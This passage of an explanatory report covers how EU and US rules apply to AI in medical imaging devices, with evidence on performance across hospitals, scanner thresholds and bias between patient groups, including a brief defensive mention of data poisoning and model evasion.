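The manufacturer must also run a quality management system under Article 17 and monitor the product in use under Article 72. A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

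Much of this is familiar to device manufacturers because the MDR already requires risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale. The AI Act lets a manufacturer prepare one technical file and one declaration of conformity for both laws. But the MDR has no detailed rules on training data and no general duty to log a program's activity. Its risk management covers health and safety, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act also covers fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination.

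The AI Act also gives notified bodies more power to examine products. A notified body can get full access to the training, validation and test data where necessary for its assessment. If it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it can run its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. These powers could be important for products whose published scores are hard to interpret.

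Companies that supply foundation models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting a model for the businesses that build on it. These duties concern the model in general, and meeting them does not show that it is fit for any medical use. The EU's AI Office supervises these models and many products whose makers developed the underlying model themselves. Medical devices are an exception, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of this year's changes. National authorities would still supervise a diagnostic device that a developer built from its own multimodal model.

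### The new timetable

The high-risk duties for devices were originally due to start on August 2, 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year. It entered into force on July 27, 2026. The legislators' main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

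| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers of new chatbots have to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicated duties it will limit |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties start for a separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
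| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices |

The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on whether standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. Manufacturers can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

Manufacturers of medical devices that triage emergency patients may have less time than the table suggests, because the list of sensitive uses includes emergency triage systems. Under the amending regulation, these devices follow the assessment procedure in device law, but their manufacturers would still be unwise to assume that the 2028 date applies.

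To assess high-risk AI, notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act as well as the one they hold for devices. Under certain conditions, those already designated for devices can do this work without the AI Act designation for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the device duties start. The EU has tried to speed up designation by allowing a single application for both. If many notified bodies still miss the January 2028 deadline, manufacturers could be legally required to have their devices assessed when few organisations are able to do it.

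A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before August 2, 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The law firm Cooley notes a separate deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could matter to public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

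Under this exemption, most AI-enabled devices in European hospitals in late 2028 will probably not have been assessed under the AI Act. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even though they may need to retrain a machine-learning model to keep it accurate.

### Reducing the overlap

The amending regulation lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties where device law already provides equivalent or better protection. Any limit must leave the Act's overall level of protection intact. The Commission can limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not the duty to monitor systems after sale under Article 72. It must specify which systems and duties are affected, and on what conditions.

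The quality management duty looks like a good candidate for replacement by device law, because manufacturers already run such a system under the MDR, but the data governance duty does not, because device law has few equivalent rules. Until the Commission acts, manufacturers must prepare to meet both sets of duties in full.

The regulation also narrows the term "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Features that only assist the user, improve efficiency or add convenience do not count unless their failure would be dangerous. An AI feature that rearranges a CT scanner's menu to suit the operator would therefore fall outside the high-risk class, but one that removes noise from the images could remain in it, because a fault might erase a small tumour.

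This change has little effect on most diagnostic software. A program sold on its own to find fractures is itself the medical device, so it is high-risk whether or not it counts as a safety component.

### Standards and official guidance

The AI Act is worded in general terms. Article 10, for instance, requires "sufficiently representative" data but does not specify how many hospitals or patients that means. Such details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows one is presumed to meet the legal duty it covers. Without a standard, the manufacturer has to persuade its notified body case by case that it complies, and two notified bodies may reach different conclusions.

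Device manufacturers have long used the standards ISO 13485 for quality systems and ISO 14971 for risk management. The corresponding standards for the AI Act are behind schedule. The amending regulation requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product law together. These are meant to build on the AI Act standards, so they could arrive even later.

The main official guidance on how the laws fit together is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers that the MDCG and the EU's AI Board published in June 2025. It explains that a device's class under the MDR determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, and that being high-risk under the AI Act does not raise its device class. It also encourages manufacturers to build the new duties into their existing procedures. It is not binding, and it predates the amending regulation, so it does not reflect the later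 start date, the new definition of a safety component or the power to limit duties. The Commission's guidelines are due a year before the device duties start, which leaves little time because certifying a device can take more than a year.

### A fracture detector under both laws

Suppose a company develops a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays of adults and children, and a doctor reads every image. Rule 11 applies because the program informs a diagnosis. The company argues for class IIa because the doctor makes the decision. The notified body might ask about class IIb, since a missed hip fracture can lead to a more serious operation, but the MDCG's table supports class IIa.

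The company then writes its clinical evaluation, which includes a standalone test on X-rays from several hospitals and a reader study with emergency doctors. Because the intended use includes children, the notified body should ask for evidence that doctors read children's X-rays better with the program. BoneView's maker obtained its American clearance for children without a new study of that kind. If the notified body is satisfied with the evidence and the quality system, it issues a certificate, and the company can put the CE mark on the program.

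If the company sells its first copy in June 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until the company significantly changes the design.

If the company sells the first copy in September 2028, the program is high-risk from the start because it needed a notified body. In the same technical file, the company must also document where the training images came from, how it looked for bias (for example between age groups), and how a doctor can overrule a mark on an image. It must also build automatic logs into the program. The notified body checks all this in the same assessment and may ask to see the training data. The company gets one CE mark either way, but with a September launch it has to answer questions about its data that it could largely have avoided by launching in June.

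### Should devices leave the AI Act?

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of medical device law, COM(2025) 1023. An evaluation had found that the current rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The proposal would move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The AI Act applies to Section A products alongside their own product law. Only a few of its articles apply directly to Section B products, whose product law is meant to incorporate requirements like those in Articles 9 to 15. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects that, after this move, the AI Act would apply to devices only "to a very limited extent".

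Parliament had backed this idea during the talks on the Digital Omnibus. Medical Device Network reported that a large majority voted for it on March 26, 2026. The final compromise moved only machinery to Section B, so the device reform has reopened a question that legislators settled in July.

Industry groups want a single procedure. The German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI argued in E-HEALTH-COM (2026), a health technology magazine, that describing the whole assessment in the MDR would prevent contradictions and double regulation. The German chambers of commerce likewise complain in a statement (DIHK, 2026) that the AI Act adds complexity and overlapping rules. BVMed's *Medizinprodukte und In-vitro-Diagnostika* (2026), from the German medical technology association, criticises the current device rules more broadly, arguing that they make it harder for innovations to reach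 the market and so threaten patient care in the long run. The delay in the standards strengthens the industry's position, because companies are preparing for duties whose details are not yet written.

In July, the European Union's legislators rejected the claim of duplication. In the amending regulation, they wrote that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements product law "without duplicating" it. This goes too far, since the same regulation creates a power to limit duplicated duties. But the industry's argument is much stronger for quality systems and risk management than for training data and logging.

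The best-known critic is the TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against a "Sektor-Exit", the removal of a whole sector from the AI Act through the device reform. An earlier release, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, had objected to reducing controls and nearly abolishing unannounced audits. Some of the association's members are notified bodies and earn money from these checks. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), lists keeping the renewal of certificates among its aims. Its warnings therefore deserve somewhat less weight, though notified bodies also know better than most what their audits find.

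The critics are objecting to two separate changes. Moving devices to Section B would remove the notified body's explicit right to see training data and test the model, unless device law gained similar provisions, but the MDR would still require the notified body's review. The cuts to audits and certificate renewals come from other parts of the reform and would affect hip implants as well as software. The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class. Software that dropped to class I would generally lose the independent review, which seems a bigger loss than the move to Section B.

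On December 3, 2026, Parliament's public health committee approved its version of the reform. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that this version largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The same day, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. As of December 5, the full Parliament had not voted on the text, which cannot become law until Parliament and the Council agree.

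A single procedure under device law would be reasonable if it kept the duties on data and logging and the notified body's access to the model. Machinery offers a precedent: the Commission must write the AI Act's main requirements into that sector's own law, to apply by August 2, 2028. Without a similar deadline for devices, the AI Act's duties could disappear before anything replaces them. If the reform takes longer than expected, manufacturers could have to comply with the AI Act in August 2028 and then switch to a different system. An expert quoted by Medical Device Network supports bringing the AI rules into device law but expected a "disorderly transition".

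## Will the tool still work in another hospital?

A 510(k) clearance or a CE mark lets a manufacturer sell a device to any hospital in the market, even though the test data came from only a few. Another hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients or a lower rate of the disease. When the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to develop it, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. It can cause a tool to miss disease it would have caught where it was tested, or to overwhelm staff with false alarms.

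### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies a disease in its training data but isn't part of the disease. The FDA gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. If only the cancer photographs contain one, a model can score well by finding rulers.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospital network, which had supplied no training data.

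Even the 0.931 was misleading. When the researchers scored the two hospitals separately, the AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH about 80% of those without. The AUC measures how often a program scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so a program can rank most pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. When the researchers ranked the images by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

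The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, perhaps because each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images differently.

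Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an image came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the model did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the gaps in the last two rows are too large to be due to chance.

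A model trained for a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different makers, and a network could distinguish the two departments' X-rays without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the make of the machine was a clue to the diagnosis. Some shortcuts work in every hospital. A model for collapsed lungs may learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. It would do well in any test that included treated patients, but could miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

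### Recent tests of imaging tools

Developers now train on much more varied data than Zech and colleagues had. An executive at iCAD, which makes the breast-screening tool ProFound AI, said the company had used about 6 million images from more than 100 sites. Blum, Morant and colleagues ran this CE-marked product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The software gives each mammogram a score up to 100. The researchers found that a threshold of 23 best balanced sensitivity and specificity for all the machines together, and then looked for the best threshold for each type.

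| Machine | Median score | Sensitivity at the shared threshold | Best threshold for this machine | Sensitivity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% |

With separate thresholds, the software also flagged fewer mammograms, 12.7% instead of 18.6%. But it still did poorly on the Philips machine. The executive said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may be why. The Philips results are imprecise because they rest on only 35 cancers. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 48% to 81% at the shared threshold and from 60% to 90% at the machine's own threshold. The researchers also tested the software alone, whereas iCAD sells it as an aid to radiologists, who might have caught some of the cancers it missed.

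AI systems don't always do worse on images from Philips machines. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms, and all three did better on Philips images than on GE images. The threshold again mattered a great deal. With a threshold set on Philips images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images than with one set on GE images. Using a threshold set on GE images for Philips images raised cancer detection by 11% to 33%, but also raised the false positive rate by 63% to 442%.

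A sound model can therefore fail because its threshold for flagging patients is badly chosen. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography system on past images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system found 54% of cancers, including those that came to light up to 39 months later, while the first human reader found 44%. Its specificity was about one point lower than the reader's, and its performance held up at all five services. The team then ran it at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. At the two services that run these sites, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.98 both before and after the move to these sites. But the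 team had set the threshold on images from about 2016, and the London images were from 2023. After the team reset the threshold, the system flagged 6.7% and 10%.

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a more extreme British case. At the vendor's threshold, the software recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration cut the recall rate to 13.0%, but a later software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled it.

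A tool's positive results are less likely to be correct where a disease is rarer, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a CE-marked chest X-ray tool on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Across the hospitals, 4% to 33% of patients had fluid around the lungs, and 14% to 89% of the tool's positive results for fluid were correct. With the tool's overall sensitivity (84%) and specificity (87%) at every hospital, the difference in disease rates alone would make the share of correct positive results range from about 22% to 76%. Sensitivity for fluid also varied, from 69% to 91%, but one hospital had only 13 patients with the condition, so this range is much less certain.

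A tool's measured sensitivity also depends on how severe the disease is in a hospital's patients. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested Aidoc's brain-bleed software on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva. The software's sensitivity was 84%, against 96.4% for the trainee radiologists on duty. The comparison probably favors the trainees, because the reference standard was the report of a senior radiologist who had checked their work. The software found 95.2% of bleeds at several sites in the head but only 69.2% of those at a single site. At those rates, a hospital where 20% of bleeds were at a single site would measure a sensitivity of 90%, and one where 70% were would measure 77%, even with the same software and scanners. This may help explain why six studies of the product, including this one,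 found sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%.

Some tools perform almost as well in another hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a review of six studies, includes a CE-marked tool for prostate cancer whose sensitivity was 96% on internal data and 95% on external data, though its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Training methods can also improve performance on external data. For a model that detects multiple sclerosis lesions, adding computer-generated images to the training data raised the external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933.

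Independent tests of marketed products tend to give disappointing results, though. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) pooled 44 studies and found a sensitivity of 77% for commercial products and 88% for other models. The studies tested every commercial product on external data, but only some of the other models. The two groups contain different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one model's sensitivity fell on external data.

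### What regulators ask for

The FDA's draft guidance addresses distribution shift mainly through the choice of test data. It suggests using data from three US sites, says that a single site is generally not enough, and recommends including different kinds of hospital, such as a large academic centre and a community hospital. It also recommends that manufacturers break down their results by site, patient group and equipment, including the brand. Where the risk justifies it, they should also test how well the model performs when its inputs or conditions of use change in foreseeable ways.

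This is sensible, because a shortcut is very hard to detect when the training and test data both contain it. But each subgroup may have too few patients to show much. Unless a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" of patients in it. A manufacturer could meet that request with 35 cancers imaged on one type of machine and still not know whether its software would find half of all cancers imaged on that type or four-fifths.

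Repeatability and reproducibility studies address another part of the problem. One that compared scores across machines could have exposed the difference that Blum and colleagues found. The FDA accepts simulated data or phantoms, which are objects that stand in for a patient, so the same women need not be X-rayed three times. These studies can't rule out shortcuts, because a model may recognise a hospital's metal token every time.

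If a tool performs badly in some patients, the FDA may limit its intended use, and the manufacturer can state known limitations on the label. These measures only work if someone has found the limitation. The Swiss programme had a licence to use ProFound AI on all three machines, but its radiologists didn't know beforehand that the scores would differ.

In Europe, Article 15 of the AI Act will require an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from August 2028. Manufacturers will have to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them (activeMind.legal, *Article 15*). Robustness includes resilience to errors and inconsistencies (summary in INNOQ, *Article 15*). Backup or fail-safe plans are one possible way to achieve robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). For example, triage software that can't process a scan could return it to the radiologist's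 normal queue with a warning.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose a device learns from the reports of radiologists who have seen its suggestions. If they accept a wrong suggestion, the error enters the training data and the device becomes more likely to repeat it. Manufacturers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

The Article doesn't specify how many hospitals or types of scanner a manufacturer must test. It leaves the measurement methods to later work that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

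### Deliberate manipulation

Someone may also change a model's data on purpose. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. The FDA's draft describes two such attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts false or altered data into a model's training data. In model evasion, the attacker alters an input, such as a scan, so that the model misclassifies it.

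US law imposes cybersecurity duties on "cyber devices", which are broadly devices with software that can connect to the internet. For those that use AI, the FDA recommends at least fuzz testing and penetration testing. In fuzz testing, the manufacturer feeds the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the system. Fuzz testing could easily miss a doctored scan, because the scan can still be a valid file.

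The FDA therefore also suggests strictly checking inputs and using adversarial training, in which developers train the model on deliberately altered examples. It warns that this training can make a model less accurate and asks manufacturers to explain how they handled the trade-off. To guard against poisoning, it suggests integrity checks such as cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed.

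### Should every hospital run its own test?

Zech and colleagues favoured testing at a varied group of outside hospitals. A central test like this can include many patients, a regulator can check it once, and small hospitals benefit without doing any work. Kelly and colleagues' study of five services shows how informative such testing can be.

But the same system needed new thresholds as soon as it reached the London sites. Accuracy depends on the combination of software, machine and patients, and Schurz et al. point out that full trials of every combination would cost too much. Blum et al. and Basar et al. both conclude that hospitals should validate a tool on their own data before they rely on it.

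Many hospitals see too few cases to measure a tool's sensitivity. Radiologists in the Swiss programme found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so a clinic would have to screen about 20,000 women to collect 100 cancers. It would also need a link to a cancer registry to learn about the cancers that everyone missed. Most breast clinics can't do this, but a large emergency department can measure sensitivity for a common problem. Geneva's emergency department, for example, saw 331 brain bleeds in three months.

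A clinic can still run a smaller test by leaving the software running silently for a few weeks and comparing how often it flags patients on each machine. The clinic can then spot a badly set threshold without waiting for any diagnoses. The team in London noticed its problem this way after about two weeks. This check wouldn't show whether the tool misses cancers, and the London figures varied so much from week to week that a small shift could go unnoticed.

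Neither the FDA's draft nor Article 15 requires a hospital to test a tool before using it, since both address the manufacturer. A hospital that wants a local test will usually have to pay for it or negotiate it into the purchase. The Geneva study needed a separate route for the images, a restricted archive, an informatics analyst to hold the results and a radiologist with more than 20 years' experience to check the software's marks. A university hospital has such people, but a small hospital may not. The small hospital's patients and equipment may also differ most from those at the academic centres where developers often collect data.

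Manufacturers should bear most of the cost because they know their models and profit from selling them, but they also have an interest in a favourable result. VAI.B, the Swedish platform behind Schurz and colleagues' study, is a promising compromise. Research groups, hospitals and regional cancer centres share mammograms from three regions and use them to validate, calibrate and compare AI systems. A regional body like this could set thresholds for hospitals that lack the staff to do so, and each hospital would then only need to do the silent run.

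The manufacturer would still have to give its customers central test results for every type of machine its licence covers. Blum and colleagues also want companies to disclose which machines and patients their training data came from. iCAD had not published this in detail. If a company has no test results for a machine, it should leave that machine off the licence.

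## How do regulators look for bias between patient groups?

A device that works well overall in a hospital may still work badly for some patients there. It is biased between groups if it makes more errors in one group than in another, or if one group benefits less from it. Regulators mostly look at sex, age, race and ethnicity. The FDA defines AI bias more broadly, as a tendency to produce systematically incorrect results because of limits in the training data or mistaken assumptions in the learning process. That definition also covers shortcuts, such as relying on a hospital's metal token, regardless of which patients they harm.

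### Where bias comes from

The simplest cause of bias is having too little data from some groups of patients. If the training data contain few X-rays of young women, the model has few examples from which to learn how disease looks in them, and nobody will notice the problem if the test data contain few as well. The FDA has a similar concern about data from abroad, where the patients and the standard of care may differ from those in the US.

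A flawed reference standard can hide bias even when every group is well represented. Suppose radiologists miss a disease more often in women than in men, and a developer uses their reports to train and test a model. The measured sensitivity could be the same for both sexes even though the model misses more disease in women. Only a better reference standard, such as a biopsy or a later scan, would reveal the difference.

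Bias can also come from a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one the developer cares about. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' medical needs from their health spending. People with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were.

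### Equal error rates can mean different things

Researchers have several definitions of fairness. Equal opportunity requires a device to have the same sensitivity in every group, and equalised odds also requires the same specificity. A doctor might care more about whether a positive result is equally likely to be right in every group, which also depends on how common the disease is in each one.

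A device might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two patient groups. If 10% of people in the first group have the disease, the device flags 90 of every 100 people who have it and 90 of every 900 who don't, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. If 2% of people in the second group have the disease, a positive result is right only 16% of the time. If every positive result leads to a biopsy, the first group has one needless biopsy for each case found, and the second has more than five for each case found.

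No adjustment can remove this conflict completely. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} \times \frac{\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}}$$

If a device has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group but prevalence differs, its predictive values must also differ, unless it gives no false positives. In a group with 2% prevalence, the device would need a specificity of about 98% for half of its positive results to be correct, without losing sensitivity. A higher threshold might achieve that specificity, but the device would then miss more disease.

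A manufacturer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters for the intended use. Equal sensitivity seems the better aim for software that orders scans for a radiologist to read, since the main danger is a missed emergency. If a positive result leads straight to surgery, equal positive predictive value matters more.

### What the FDA and the AI Act ask for

In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks for the sex, age, race and ethnicity of the patients in both the training and the test data, where available. The manufacturer should plan its subgroup analyses before the test and report the results, because good performance in some groups can hide poor performance in others. A manufacturer without demographic data should explain why the evaluation is still sound and how it has controlled the resulting risks. The FDA does not set a maximum difference between groups, and for most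 groups it asks only for reasonable numbers of patients.

In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act will require training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people and setting the device is intended for. Manufacturers will have to examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent and correct them, and identify gaps in the data.

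Article 10 also requires manufacturers to state their assumptions about what the data measure, which could help catch poor proxies. A company that had to write "health spending measures medical need" might notice the problem, and a notified body could challenge it. But the Article doesn't set a maximum gap in error rates between patient groups either.

To look for ethnic bias, a developer needs to know patients' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. Article 10 of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. This year's amendments extended the permission to other AI systems and to AI models, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The use must be strictly necessary, and developers must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data. If they use sensitive data, they must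 pseudonymise it, control access, limit sharing and delete it in good time. According to Cooley, the Commission had proposed a looser test, but Parliament and the Council restored the strict necessity requirement.

The extension probably matters less for devices, most of which are high-risk anyway, than for the foundation models that some devices run on. Orrick points out that it doesn't require anyone to look for bias. It also doesn't help when the necessary data was never collected. PadChest, a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays that researchers often use for testing, records sex and age but not race, so even a developer with full legal permission couldn't use it to compare ethnic groups.

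### How small groups hide large gaps

Suppose a manufacturer tests its software on 500 patients who have the disease, and the software detects 450 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Twenty of the 500 belong to a minority group, and the software detects 18 of them. The sensitivity in that group is also 90%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If the true sensitivity in the group were only 75%, the software would still detect 18 or more of 20 patients about one time in eleven.

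The number of diseased patients needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true sensitivities in the two groups. For 90% and 80%, this gives about 200 diseased patients per group. For 90% and 85%, it gives about 680.

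Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, applied similar reasoning to software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points in each sex, a study needs at least 139 men and 139 women with the disease. At 10% prevalence, that means testing about 2,800 people. They judged 14 of 21 published datasets too small. Even with 139 patients of each sex, the difference between the two sensitivities would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

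When a study gives only an overall result, the possible gap is much wider. If *S* is the overall sensitivity and *x* is a group's share of the diseased patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

For one widely studied chest X-ray product, average sensitivity was 84% and women made up 47% of patients. If women also made up 47% of the patients with disease, sensitivity in women could be as low as 66% without changing the average. In a group that made up 14% of the patients with disease, the software could miss every case. These figures are arithmetical limits, not estimates. Real gaps that large are unlikely, but an overall score can't rule them out.

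### Fairness at one hospital may not last at the next

Models trained only to find disease in chest X-rays also pick up the patient's age, sex and race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether this leads to bias. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, varying the disease, training method and settings, and tested them on images from other American sites, Spain and Vietnam. Their main measure was how often a model wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy.

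Models whose internal features revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger gaps between groups. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points for some tasks. Training methods that suppress demographic information could close gaps on the Boston images with little loss of overall accuracy. But models with smaller gaps often had larger differences in calibration, which is how closely a predicted risk matches the share of patients who are actually ill.

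A small gap in Boston also didn't reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites. A gap can widen when a model is tested on images from another site. One model trained on Stanford images wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate at Stanford, but on the Boston images that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

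These were research models, but the result still weakens any assurance a manufacturer bases on subgroup results from a few sites. The researchers found a partial remedy in choosing models whose features revealed the least about demographics. On average, these models had smaller gaps at new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston.

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so their developers don't need to label each disease by hand. In theory, this could keep some of the labellers' biases out of the models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a research model that learned from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. On 666 images from Stanford, it was about as accurate overall as three radiologists. But for the three conditions in the main comparison,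 the model's rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between Black women and white men.

On the much larger Boston collection, CheXzero wrongly called sick women healthy about 20 percentage points more often at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. Groups with more of these errors generally had fewer false alarms. One would expect this if a single threshold suits some groups better than others, as it did with the mammography machines. Separate thresholds might narrow the gap, but only if hospitals were willing to treat the same score differently depending on a patient's age or race.

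Some of the study's other figures are less reliable. In the Spanish collection, the largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a published 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval looks too narrow, because only 102 images showed multiple nodules. Even if half of them came from women, the uncertainty should be roughly 15 to 20 points either way. The researchers also compared 48 findings, so chance alone would have produced some large gaps.

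The same team asked three experienced radiologists to guess patients' demographics from 480 X-rays. The radiologists guessed race only slightly better than chance, while a simple classifier using CheXzero's internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. A radiologist who checks such a model's output is therefore unlikely to notice when the model relies on race.

### Changing only the description of the patient

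Testers can check a language model for bias by keeping the medical facts of a case constant and changing only the description of the patient. Omar and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account by their institution, Mount Sinai. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

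This kind of test has the advantage of not needing a reference standard. A patient's income shouldn't affect which scan they get for chest pain, whichever scan is correct. Other differences are harder to judge. For example, a doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test diagnostic accuracy. The researchers made eight versions of each of 286 published radiology cases by changing the patient's race and sex, then gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since succeeded by newer models. They concluded that the models showed racial and sex biases, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning might reduce these biases.

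Their results don't support that conclusion. Of 216 comparisons between races, 10 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 11. Of 72 comparisons between sexes, 4 were significant, which is also about what chance would produce. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons because they wanted to explore possible biases. A fairer reading is that changing the label had little or no effect on the accuracy of these diagnoses.

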